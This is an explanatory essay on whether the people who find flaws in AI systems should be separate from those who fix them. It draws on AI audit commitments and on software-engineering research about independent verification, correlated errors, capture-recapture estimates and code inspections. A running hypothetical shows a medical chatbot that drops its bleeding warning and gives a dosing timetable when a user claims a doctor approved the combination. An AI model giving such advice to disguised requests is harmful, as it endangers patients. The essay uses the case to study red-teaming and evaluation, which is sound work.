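# Should the people who find AI system flaws be separate from those who fix them?

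## Who finds flaws in an AI system, who fixes them, and what independence means

Companies that build AI systems search them for flaws, repair what they find and publish an account of how safe the result is. Often one team does all of this. Other industries, such as aviation and financial reporting, have long assigned some of the checking to separate people, and governments now want something similar for AI. In September 2026 six developers signed a White House accord, which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) summed up as a plan for independent audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury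 and colleagues, 2026) describes several state laws, including one in Illinois that will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits for catastrophic risk from 2028. Hiring an auditor does not settle who repairs the flaws the auditor finds, or who checks the repairs.

A *finder* is a person, team, or AI model that looks for flaws in a system. A *fixer* is whoever changes the system to remove a flaw. A *combined team* does both jobs.

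### One flaw, five steps

A hypothetical chatbot answers health questions from the public. One user asks whether a blood thinner and a common painkiller are safe together, and the chatbot warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding. Another user says a doctor has approved the combination and asks only how many hours to leave between doses. The chatbot gives a timetable without a warning.

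*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *flaw* as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a system to violate a written or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The pill timetable therefore counts as a flaw even before anyone follows it. If a user comes to harm, the harm is an *incident*.

One way to find flaws in an AI system is to set up a *red team*, a group that attacks or misuses the system on purpose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to American war games in which "blue teams" fought an enemy "red team". Cybersecurity adopted the term, and AI developers later borrowed it from that field. AI red-teamers typically start from a list of things the model must not do and try one phrasing after another until it does one of them. CSET warns that a red team can prove that a weakness exists, but failing to find one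 does not prove that there is none.

The *detection rate* is the share of the flaws present that a finder finds. If a chatbot has ten dangerous phrasings and a tester finds four, the rate is 40%. Outside a planned experiment, nobody knows the total. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2005), therefore divides the number of flaws the checkers found by the number found by all sources together. If users' complaints add one flaw to the tester's four, the measured rate is four out of five, or 80%, twice the true rate. IEEE also cautions that a low rate may mean that the checkers are weak or that the developers had already caught most of the flaws. Neither rate shows which flaws a finder misses. A *blind spot* is a kind of flaw that a finder tends to overlook because of how it thinks or what it already believes. For example,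 developers who assume that people ask about danger openly may never try the sentence about the doctor.

The finder then has to tell someone who can fix the flaw, which takes one message inside a combined team but can be hard for an outsider. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found forms with as few as 7 fields and as many as 53. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, yet of these details, most forms have a set field only for the model's name. Many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed. An outsider may well spot a flaw the developers missed, but that doesn't help if the report never reaches someone who can fix it.

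Fixing, or *remediation*, comes next, and some fixes go deeper than others. An engineer can block the exact sentence about the doctor in minutes, but the block fails as soon as a user writes "pharmacist" instead. A deeper fix is to retrain the model on hundreds of disguised dosing questions. If the model is closed, meaning its developer keeps the underlying numerical weights private, no one else can retrain it unless the developer shares them. For these products, separating finders from fixers mostly means that outsiders find the flaws or check the fixes, while the developer still makes the fixes.

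After the repair, somebody runs a *retest* to see whether the flaw is gone. If the retest only repeats the original sentence, the crude block passes. A *fresh test* uses material the fixers never saw, such as a different pair of medicines, a worried parent, or a question in Portuguese. The difference matters for any published score, because a score on questions the fixers had seen can rise faster than safety does.

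Finally, the developer's leadership normally decides whether to release the product, and often whether outsiders may test it first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework 25% for its provisions on outside replication because the company commits to outside testing only where it judges that a release warrants it.

Any of the five steps can go to different people, so "separate" has no single meaning. One company might hire outsiders to find flaws and let its own engineers judge whether the repairs worked. Another might find and fix flaws itself and hire outsiders only for the retest. Both could truthfully advertise outside testing, but a customer would learn quite different things from the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, cites a real case of the first kind, in which government testers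 in Britain and the United States found safety issues in unreleased models and the developers dealt with them before release.

### From one engineer to a government body

Finding and fixing are least separate when a single engineer writes the chatbot's safety instructions and then tries to make the chatbot violate them. In a combined team, different people may write and test an instruction, but they share a deadline and probably the same assumptions about how patients talk.

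A company can also have a different team look for flaws, as ordinary software firms have done for decades. Florence (2012), in *Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V)*, describes programmers who test their own components, a separate test team that checks the requirements and interfaces before production, and independent checkers who are separate from both. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says companies can add outside assessment where appropriate to confirm their claims, bring in an independent method or supply missing expertise.

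A company can also hire outsiders to find flaws, such as a security firm on contract. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside evaluation of the leading models usually happens because the developer opts in or commissions and pays for it, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases.

Other finders are outsiders with no tie to the company, such as academics, journalists, hobbyist hackers and ordinary users. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) makes the case for them largely on their number and variety. It estimates that about a billion people used these systems, in tens of languages, and the companies' internal teams probably did not have fluent speakers of all of them. Outsiders also include doctors and lawyers, who would notice things about the medical chatbot that a programmer would not.

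Government bodies make up the last group. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of public AI testing bodies, includes nine countries and the European Union. A public body does not depend on the developer for its budget, but taking part in a joint test does not guarantee control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenya's institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models.

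People often classify these arrangements by the evaluator's tie to the developer. In *first-party evaluation*, the developer evaluates its own system. In *second-party evaluation*, the evaluators are outsiders whom the developer invites or hires, and in *third-party evaluation*, they are outsiders with no such tie. Longpre puts the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in the second group with OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, presumably because the institute tests unreleased models by agreement with their makers. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "third-party" more broadly, applying it even to auditors paid by the company they audit. The narrower sense is more useful because it shows whether an evaluator has a tie to the developer. Under that definition, the auditors hired by the White House signatories will be second-party evaluators.

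### Three kinds of independence

Engineers who build submarines and spacecraft use more exact terms. Florence describes *verification* as checking whether a team is building the product right, and *validation* as checking whether it is building the right product. For the chatbot, verification would check whether it obeys a written rule against dosing advice for dangerous combinations, and validation would check whether the rule protects real patients. When a body outside the development team does this work, engineers call it independent verification and validation, or *independent verification* for short. IEEE 1012 divides independence into three parts.

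*Technical independence* means that the checkers form their own understanding of the problem and did not help develop the system. They also use their own test tools, or examine any shared tool for errors that could hide flaws in the product. If the chatbot's developers and checkers both rely on an automatic grader that wrongly marks a dosing timetable as harmless, both will miss the flaw.

*Managerial independence* means the checkers belong to an organisation separate from the one that develops the system and manages the programme. They choose what to examine, how and when. They report their findings to the developers and programme management at the same time, and the developers have no right to approve the text first.

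*Financial independence* means that someone other than the developer controls the checkers' budget. IEEE is concerned partly about bias and partly about practicalities, since developers tend to take money from the checkers when a project runs late.

These definitions come from the standard's 2004 edition, which IEEE (2025) has since revised. NASA names the same three parameters in its software handbook.

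A checker can have one kind of independence without another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a study of Space Shuttle software, gives the example of a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The office had managerial independence from the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director, but it lacked financial independence because part of its money came from the programme. The US Navy kept technical, managerial and financial independence on its Trident submarines by having one naval laboratory write the software and a separate one check it.

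| Who looks for flaws | Party | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who fixes them | First | None | None | None |
| The combined team | First | Minimal at most | Minimal at most | Minimal at most |
| Another team in the company | First | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| A hired outsider | Second | Full, if it builds its own tests | Depends on the contract | Weak: the developer pays |
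| An outsider with no tie | Third | Full | Full | Full, unless it lives on the developer's free credits |
| A government body | Usually second | Full, if it builds its own tests | Full, except over access | Full |

The grades for the combined team and for another team in the company roughly follow the ones IEEE gives to "embedded" and "internal" checking; the others extend its definitions to AI by analogy. (IEEE's "embedded" checkers are the developer's own staff, whereas an *embedded evaluator* at an AI company is an outsider with employee-like access.)

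It is hard to say whether a hired outsider is independent, and the engineering sources do not quite agree. When a lead contractor pays a second firm to check a project it runs, IEEE treats the second firm as financially independent because the lead contractor sets aside a separate budget. The National Academies stress instead that these checkers take both their direction and their funding from the organisation that directs the developers. The National Academies' stricter view seems right for an AI auditor whose client can choose another auditor next year.

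Independence also has drawbacks. The US Air Force told the National Academies that the further its checkers were from the development team, the longer their findings took to arrive. Florence adds that independent verification of complex and critical systems can cost as much as development. IEEE's three parts of independence also don't cover everything an AI evaluator needs. Adan and colleagues also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat their tests, and that their institution last long enough to keep testing as new models appear. A university group may have no ties to the chatbot's maker and still be unable to see how the chatbot works inside.

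### Finding more, and being believed

Separation might lead to more flaws being found and make the reported results easier to believe, two benefits that are easily confused. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a common problem in which a company's statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders without a conflict of interest often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

Suppose a hospital is considering buying the medical chatbot, which has ten dangerous phrasings. A combined team with access to the training data and usage logs searches for two months, finds nine of them, fixes them, and announces that the chatbot now answers 99% of test questions safely. The search was excellent, but from the announcement alone, the hospital can't tell this team from one that found only three phrasings and then wrote an easy test.

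Now suppose a university researcher with a week and access only to the public version finds two of the ten dangerous phrasings and publishes their exact wording. The hospital has every reason to believe her, because anyone can type them in and see the timetable appear, but the other eight remain. If she had honestly reported finding nothing, the hospital would have learned very little, because the value of a clean result depends on how thorough the search was.

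An arrangement can also fail on both counts. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have limited outside evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded very short turnaround times. An auditor who gets two days with the chatbot, no logs and a contract that lets the company edit the findings will probably miss most of the ten phrasings and persuade nobody. Government testers with good access and the freedom to publish could in principle do well on both.

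Researchers can measure part of the credibility problem through the *authorship effect*, the gap between the results a product's makers report and the results others get for the same product. Evidence on how many flaws a separate finder catches comes from experiments on people and AI models, and from the records of software projects and companies. Evidence on how much to trust a reported result comes from comparisons of makers' figures with outsiders', studies of auditors paid by the firms they audit, reviews of AI companies' own assessments, and accident inquiries.

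## Why separation could find more flaws or fewer

A second finder helps only by catching flaws that the first one misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the medical chatbot has 100 flaws and two finders each catch 60 of them. Each finder alone misses 40, but together they could miss anywhere from 0 to 40, depending on how much the two sets of missed flaws overlap.

If their misses are unrelated, the second finder misses 40% of the 40 flaws the first one left, and 16 survive.

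Now suppose that 50 of the flaws are easy and 50 are hard, and that each finder catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each finder alone still catches 60. But the first leaves 5 easy flaws and 35 hard ones, and the second also misses 70% of the hard ones, so this time 25 flaws survive.

Finally, suppose the two finders have opposite strengths. One is a pharmacist who catches 90% of the 50 flaws that involve drug doses and 30% of the 50 that involve disguised requests. The other is a hacker with those rates reversed. Each again catches 60 flaws, but together they miss only 7.

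Every finder in these pairs has the same detection rate, so a company that chose finders by that rate alone couldn't tell which pair it had hired.

### How often two finders miss the same flaw

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the general rule. For each flaw, let *a* be the chance that finder A misses it and *b* the chance that finder B does. Averaged over all the flaws,

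share missed by both = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance measures whether *a* and *b* rise and fall together from one flaw to the next. It is the average, over all flaws, of *a*'s difference from its average multiplied by *b*'s difference from its average. In the easy-and-hard case, both finders have a miss rate of 0.1 on easy flaws and 0.7 on hard ones, which is 0.3 below and 0.3 above their average of 0.4. The product is 0.09 for both kinds of flaw, so the pair misses 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.09, or 25%. With opposite strengths, one finder is 0.3 above average wherever the other is 0.3 below, so the covariance is −0.09 and the pair misses 0.16 − 0.09, or 7%.

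The formula assumes the finders don't influence each other while they work. They can still miss the same flaws, because a flaw that A missed is probably a hard one, and B will probably miss it too. In the easy-and-hard case, B misses 40% of all flaws but more than 60% of the ones A missed.

When the second finder works exactly like the first, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. Repeating the same method therefore never does better than it would if the misses were unrelated, and it nearly always does worse. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes a controlled experiment that fits this pattern, in which two code inspectors did significantly better than one, but four did little better than two.

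The reasoning comes from research on *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. Engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently, as they assumed hardware parts do. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that versions fail independently only if programmers are equally likely to mishandle every input. They compare the problem to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

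A gap that small can matter a lot when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they assumed that all programmers handle about 99% of inputs correctly and that between 1% and 10% of programmers fail on each of the others. Under this assumption, a single version fails about twice in 10,000 runs. To bring the failure rate below one in a billion, an engineer would need 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

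*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. One team may then find easy what another finds hard, which makes them less likely to fail together. In principle, joint failures can be even rarer than if the teams failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues concede that this is unlikely for whole programs but consider it more plausible for fault-finding, where one person can read the code while another runs it. Finders also have an easier task than voting programs, because only one finder needs to spot a flaw.

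Littlewood and colleagues tested the idea on data from a railway-signalling experiment. Psychologists had trained half of 88 computer science students to check programs by reading the code and the other half to test programs by running them. Each student then examined two programs, each with eight planted faults. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. The two groups missed different faults: 94% of the testers missed one that only 15% of the checkers missed, while 81% of the checkers missed another that only 28% of the testers missed.

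Across both programs, checkers missed 43% of the faults on average and testers missed 48%. Littlewood and colleagues used the students' miss rates on each fault to calculate that two checkers together would miss 24%, two testers 31%, and one of each 19%. The mixed pair would have missed 21% if the two methods' misses had been unrelated. In one of the two programs, the faults that checkers missed more often tended slightly to be the ones testers missed more often too, and the mixed pair still beat both same-method pairs. These calculations use 16 faults and students' individual scores, so they don't show how real pairs would have worked. But Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if two methods do equally well when applied twice, using each once always beats using either one twice.

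A combined team gets the same benefit without an outsider if one member reads the chatbot's training examples while another attacks it. An outside firm that runs the same attacks as the developer adds little. Separation helps find more flaws to the extent that outsiders bring different methods, knowledge or beliefs about how the product will fail.

### Programs written 3,000 miles apart

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a small anti-missile program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor.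 They told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The cases were different for each program, so that a shared test would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

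Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Programmers at different universities made the same faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blame these faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, and they found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain them. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several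 faults that others also made.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote them as objecting that the student programmers in the experiment had worked casually and tested too little, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. The critics pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

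Knight and Leveson answered that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. They also argued that their critics' 64-page specification had dictated much of the design, leaving less room for variety than their own six-page one. They noted that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since run the same kind of test on 20 programs written at four universities and also rejected independence.

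Knight and Leveson have the better case on the narrow question of independence, because their critics had not measured it. The critics have a point about scale, and Knight and Leveson themselves wrote that their result might not extend to other programs. The dispute was still open in 2005, when Cai, Lyu (one of the original critics) and Vouk called the correlation of faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of one program now that language models write code cheaply. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether AI models share one another's errors.

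Duplication still greatly reduced failures in the experiment, though by less than if the programs had failed independently. In the figures Knight and Leveson give in their reply, a single program failed on about 7 cases in 10,000, while a vote among three programs failed on about 0.4 in 10,000, roughly a seventeenth as often.

Writing a program is also a different job from finding faults in one, but Knight and Leveson suggest that if programmers tend to make a certain error, the people who design the tests probably tend to make it too. They cite a study of eight program versions, by Leveson and a colleague, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. If the same holds for the chatbot, a separate red team could miss the request that mentions a doctor's approval because, like the developers, they didn't imagine anyone asking that way.

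### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two finders who work separately can also help to estimate how many flaws both of them missed. Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then making a second catch. If most of the second catch carries marks, the lake probably holds few other fish. Software researchers borrowed this method, called *capture-recapture*, and treat each finder's list of flaws as a catch:

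estimated total = (flaws A found) × (flaws B found) ÷ (flaws both found)

The estimate is right when the finders' misses are unrelated. In the easy-and-hard case, the two finders share 45 flaws, about 40 of them easy. The formula estimates the total as 60 × 60 ÷ 45, or 80 flaws. Together they have found 75, so the estimate is that 5 remain, but the true number is 25. When the finders have opposite strengths, the estimate is too high. The table applies the formula to all three invented pairs.

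| How the finders' misses relate | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Really remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 36 | 84 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| Same flaws hard for both | 45 | 75 | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| Opposite strengths | 27 | 93 | 133 | 40 | 7 |

The method is therefore most reassuring about the pair that missed the most flaws. El-Emam and Laitenberger found the same error in computer simulations of inspections of documents with 30 defects each. In one set, each inspector had a 72% chance of catching an easy defect and an 8% chance of catching a hard one. When all 30 defects were easy, the standard formula typically estimated that there were 29. When ten of the 30 were hard, it estimated 21, and when twenty were hard, it estimated 13.

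Real inspections also tend to produce low estimates. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested six versions of the method on records from software professionals at a NASA centre, who had each searched documents containing between 15 and 29 known defects. The study combined the inspectors' lists into imaginary teams of two to six people and compared the estimates with the true counts. No version was accurate enough to recommend for teams of fewer than four. The estimates were generally too low, and with three inspectors, even the best version typically fell 27% short.

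An alternative dating from the 1970s is to plant artificial flaws and measure what share a finder catches. Briand and colleagues report the objection that planted flaws are much easier to find than natural ones, which would again make the search look more thorough than it was.

El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that a somewhat inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision, because an inspection team mostly needs to know whether to search again. The best version in their simulations led to better decisions than the common practice of never inspecting a document twice.

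Overlap between two red teams' findings is therefore hard to interpret. If outsiders attack the chatbot and find mostly the same dangerous phrasings as the developer's own team, perhaps few others exist, or perhaps both teams tried the attacks that everybody tries. The overlap alone isn't enough to tell which, but knowing how differently the two teams searched would help.

### Outsiders' knowledge and the handover

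So far, the second finder has been assumed to be as good as the first. An outsider may do worse because they lack the developer's training data, user complaints and knowledge of which fixes were rushed.

How much harm this does depends on whom the outsider replaces. In the easy-and-hard example, adding a colleague who catches 60 flaws but struggles with the same ones as the first finder leaves 25 undetected. An outsider whose misses are unrelated to the first finder's would do as well by catching only 38. An outsider who catches only 20 would leave 32, a worse result than adding the colleague. The restricted access and short deadlines that Kalkar and colleagues describe bring the number an outsider catches closer to 20.

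Some evidence suggests that the author of a piece of work should help look for its flaws. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite university studies in which the author worked with one inspector and also looked for defects. This arrangement cut costs without reducing the share of defects found. The result fits the idea that the author's knowledge at least partly makes up for any blind spots, but it doesn't show what the author would have found alone.

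Separation can also lose flaws after somebody has found them. The calculations of Littlewood and colleagues on how fault-finding improves reliability assume that every detected fault gets fixed. In practice, flaws can drop out at each step, so the chances multiply:

share removed = chance of finding × chance of reporting once found × chance of fixing once reported

Suppose, using invented rates, that outsiders find 70% of the flaws and report 95% of those, and developers fix 60% of what the outsiders report. Suppose insiders find only 50% and report 85% of those, perhaps because some don't want to delay the release, but fix 95% of what they report.

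| | Find | Report | Fix | Removed, out of 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 40 |
| Insiders | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 40 |

Outsiders could find 20 more flaws without making the product any safer. Much of their advantage can be lost when they report flaws to the developer, because a report may be too vague for the developer to reproduce the flaw, or may describe a version the company no longer sells. Records from software companies can show how large these losses are. Payment and career worries could also change how often insiders or outsiders report flaws.

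In this example, a better handover would remove more flaws than a better search. If the outsiders found 80% of the flaws instead of 70%, the number removed would rise from 40 to 46. If developers fixed 80% of the outsiders' reports instead of 60%, it would rise to 53. An outside tester with a week left might therefore get more flaws removed by writing clear instructions for reproducing those already found than by looking for new ones.

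However, about 27 of the 60 remaining flaws under the outsiders' scheme are in reports that nobody has acted on, compared with only about 2 under the insiders' scheme, where nearly all the rest are unknown or unreported. A hospital that saw the reports of the 27 flaws could warn its staff, but an attacker who saw them could exploit those flaws.

A simple count also gives every flaw equal weight. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method can be very good at finding minor faults and do little for reliability, so they repeat their calculations with each fault weighted by how often it would cause a failure. For the chatbot, one dangerous phrasing that a thousand patients type every day may matter more than forty that only a determined hacker would try. Insiders can see from the developer's usage logs which phrasings are common, so they may have an advantage on this measure that raw counts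 don't show.

A company can also use both the insiders and the outsiders in the example. If the flaws one group removes are no more or less likely than the rest to be removed by the other, the two groups together remove about 64 of the 100. If both groups remove the same flaws, the total stays at 40.

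## Experiments on whether people miss their own errors

These calculations used invented detection rates for insiders and outsiders. There are reasons to expect that real people overlook more flaws in their own work than in someone else's, and reasons to expect that they don't. A writer knows what a sentence was supposed to mean, which helps her notice when it means something else. But it can also make her read the word she intended instead of the one on the page. Many people think their own writing is harder to proofread, and in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) tested this with a writing and proofreading task.

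It is hard to compare fairly how well people spot their own errors and other people's, because they may miss their own through ignorance. A writer who can't spell "haemorrhage" will miss the error in her own leaflet, but she would miss it in a stranger's too. If she catches more of the errors in the stranger's leaflet, she could wrongly seem blind to errors in her own work. The cleanest solution is to have people judge the same piece of work twice, changing only who they believe wrote it.

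### Judging one's own argument in disguise

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues recruited 237 people in the United States online and gave each of them five short logic problems. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote down their reasons. The researchers then showed them each problem again, with an answer and an argument supposedly from another participant, and let them change their answers.

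On the fourth problem, the researchers told a participant who had chosen answer A that she had chosen answer B, and presented A, with her own written argument for it, as somebody else's. B was the right answer if A was wrong, and the most common wrong answer if A was right.

When the researchers explained the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. Of the 108 people who remained, 56% had rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected their own arguments more often when the answer was wrong (66%) than when it was right (41%).

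The share of these people with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%, but the experiment's design accounts for some of the rise. Everyone who had been wrong now believed they had picked the answer that was in fact right, so keeping that answer counted as an improvement. If people had rejected good and bad arguments equally often, about 51% would have ended up with the right answer. The remaining 11 points came from people telling good arguments from bad ones.

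Trouche and colleagues ran another experiment, with 174 people, to test whether any second look would have helped. Participants gave a quick answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for their answer and could change it. The average score was 2.9 out of five both before and after this step. For one problem, the researchers later presented participants' own arguments as another person's. Those who didn't notice the switch had earlier changed 24% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones when writing their arguments, so writing had not helped them spot mistakes. When they saw the same arguments presented as another person's, they rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

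Discover, a science magazine, pointed out that the people who noticed the trick tended to be those who had done well on the problems, so the ones left in the analysis may not have been paying much attention. In the first experiment, 64% of those with the right answer said they had noticed, compared with 41% of those with a wrong one. A careful engineer may be more like the half who said they noticed and were excluded. But only about a third of that group could pick out the switched problem, so some of them had probably missed the switch too.

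The switch made participants believe that someone else had written the argument, but it also meant that the argument contradicted what they took to be their own answer. Trouche and colleagues attribute much of the effect to this disagreement. They cite earlier experiments in which people who agreed with a conclusion were worse at telling valid arguments for it from invalid ones. If disagreement explains the effect, an outside reviewer who already believes the medical chatbot is safe may be almost as lenient as its developer, while a sceptical colleague of the developer could be a sharp critic. Moving the search for flaws to another department may therefore not give a company a more sceptical reviewer.

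### Developers who could not run their own programs

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A tester with this bias would prefer tests that the product is likely to pass. For example, a developer who expects a chatbot to refuse blunt questions about dangerous doses might test it with twenty of them. The same bias could distort a retest, because a fixer knows which wordings the repair covers and may think of those first.

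One remedy is to stop developers from testing their own work at all, as IBM's Federal Systems Division did in a method called *Cleanroom*.

 

Cleanroom development aims to keep defects out of a program from the start. Developers write code, read it and review it together, but they never run it. Separate testers run it with random inputs that imitate normal use, to measure its reliability and not to help the developers debug it.

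Selby, Basili and Baker (1986), in *Cleanroom software development*, tried the method on student teams at the University of Maryland. Ten teams used Cleanroom in a 1982 course. Five teams in the 1983 course used a more traditional approach and could run and debug their own programs. Nearly all the teams had three people, and each team had six weeks to build an email system of about 1,500 lines. The students averaged 1.6 years of professional experience. Selby tested successive versions of every team's program and told the team which tests had passed or failed. He then ran 50 random user sessions on each finished program.

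| | Cleanroom teams | Traditional teams | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions delivered | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 |
| Final tests passed, leaving out repeats of the same failure | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 |
| Final tests passed, counting repeats | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 |
| Versions delivered for testing | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.006 |

The significance level is the probability of a gap at least this large in Cleanroom's favour if the method made no difference. Researchers usually want a level below 0.05, and only the number of deliveries meets that standard. The evidence on quality depends heavily on one traditional "team" that was a single experienced programmer. Without that person, the levels for the first two rows rise to 0.197 and 0.128. Selby, who co-wrote the study, was also the tester. Since the two groups took the course in different years, he would have known which method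 each team had used. That matters most for the first row, which Selby and colleagues call a subjective measure.

Both groups had the same separate tester, so the experiment can't show what a separate tester adds. The groups differed in whether the developers also tested their own work. Stopping developers from doing so did no visible harm and may have helped, at least while someone else was testing regularly.

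The way the traditional teams checked their work may explain why they did worse than the Cleanroom teams. They estimated that they spent 52% of their checking time running the program's functions, 9% on tests based on the code's structure and 39% on reading and review. Selby and colleagues think that these developers took a tester's perspective and sometimes left out whole classes of functions as a result. This would fit confirmation bias, since a test of the "reply" command can show that replying works but won't reveal that the team never wrote a command for mailing lists. But nobody counted how many of the tests the developers expected to pass. The Cleanroom teams may instead have done better because they read their code more carefully, and reading code catches different faults from running it, as in the railway-signalling experiment.

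Most of the Cleanroom developers (86%) missed running their programs at least somewhat, though 81% said they would use the method again.

### One group with independent verifiers and one without

Researchers at Virginia Tech, funded by NASA's Langley Research Center, tested independent verification more directly. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) describes their experiment, in which two groups developed software from the same requirements, but only one had independent verifiers. The researchers recorded the faults each group found and removed in every phase.

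In an earlier report, *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), the group with verifiers found faults earlier and on average needed substantially less time to remove them. According to the 1998 report, this group's program was also substantially more robust in a test of correct operation. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, report that the group detected faults a full development phase earlier and removed them with half the effort. They also describe both groups as having done verification, but only one group's as independent. If so, the groups differed in who did the checking, which makes the comparison unusually relevant to the question of separating finders from fixers.

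The two gains probably go together. The verifiers caught ambiguous statements in the requirements and design documents, where a correction may take one sentence. Suppose the chatbot's requirements prohibit "unsafe advice", but nobody has decided whether a dosing timetable counts. A verifier who asks about this in the first week saves the developers from retraining the model in the twentieth. But a group that finds faults earlier doesn't necessarily find more of them. Of the three results, only the robustness test is evidence of how many faults were left at the end.

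With only two groups, the experiment has a sample of one for each arrangement. Even if independent verifiers had no effect, one group would almost certainly have done better than the other, and half the time it would have been the group with the verifiers. Better programmers in that group could also explain why the three results agree, since they would probably find faults early, remove them quickly and write a sturdier program. The researchers reported statistical tests, but tests on many faults from the same two groups can show only that the groups differed, not that the verifiers were the reason. Selby and colleagues had tried to balance their teams by experience and grades, but teams that used the same method still varied widely.

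Two groups can still show how independent verification might work. Arthur and Nance report that the group with verifiers produced much better documentation, which they credit to the verifiers' constant oversight and insistence that developers deal with reported problems. In the earlier calculation, this insistence raises the chance that developers fix a flaw once somebody reports it. A finder with no power to insist might not have the same effect.

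Arthur helped run the experiment, and he and Nance were arguing for independence, so their summary is not neutral. The result also needs repeating elsewhere, particularly since *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reported no improvement in two real flight software projects.

### Repairing between two searches

A team that both finds and fixes flaws can search, repair what it finds and search again, or finish searching before it repairs anything. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, compared these approaches on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where programmers were building a compiler for a telephone switching system. In each inspection, reviewers read a piece of code separately and then met to list its defects, and the code's author repaired them.

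The experiment covered 88 inspections over 18 months. For each one, the researchers randomly chose whether one or two teams would inspect the code and whether each team would have one, two or four reviewers. When there were two teams, the code's author either had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team's inspection or was not allowed to. The researchers drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers, five of whom worked on other projects.

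If the first team's defects are repaired before the second team starts, the second team spends no time on them. This helps only if the two teams would otherwise have found many of the same defects, and at Lucent they almost never did. Reviewers' lists often had no defects in common. The capture-recapture formula would then divide by zero, and Porter and colleagues decided not to use it.

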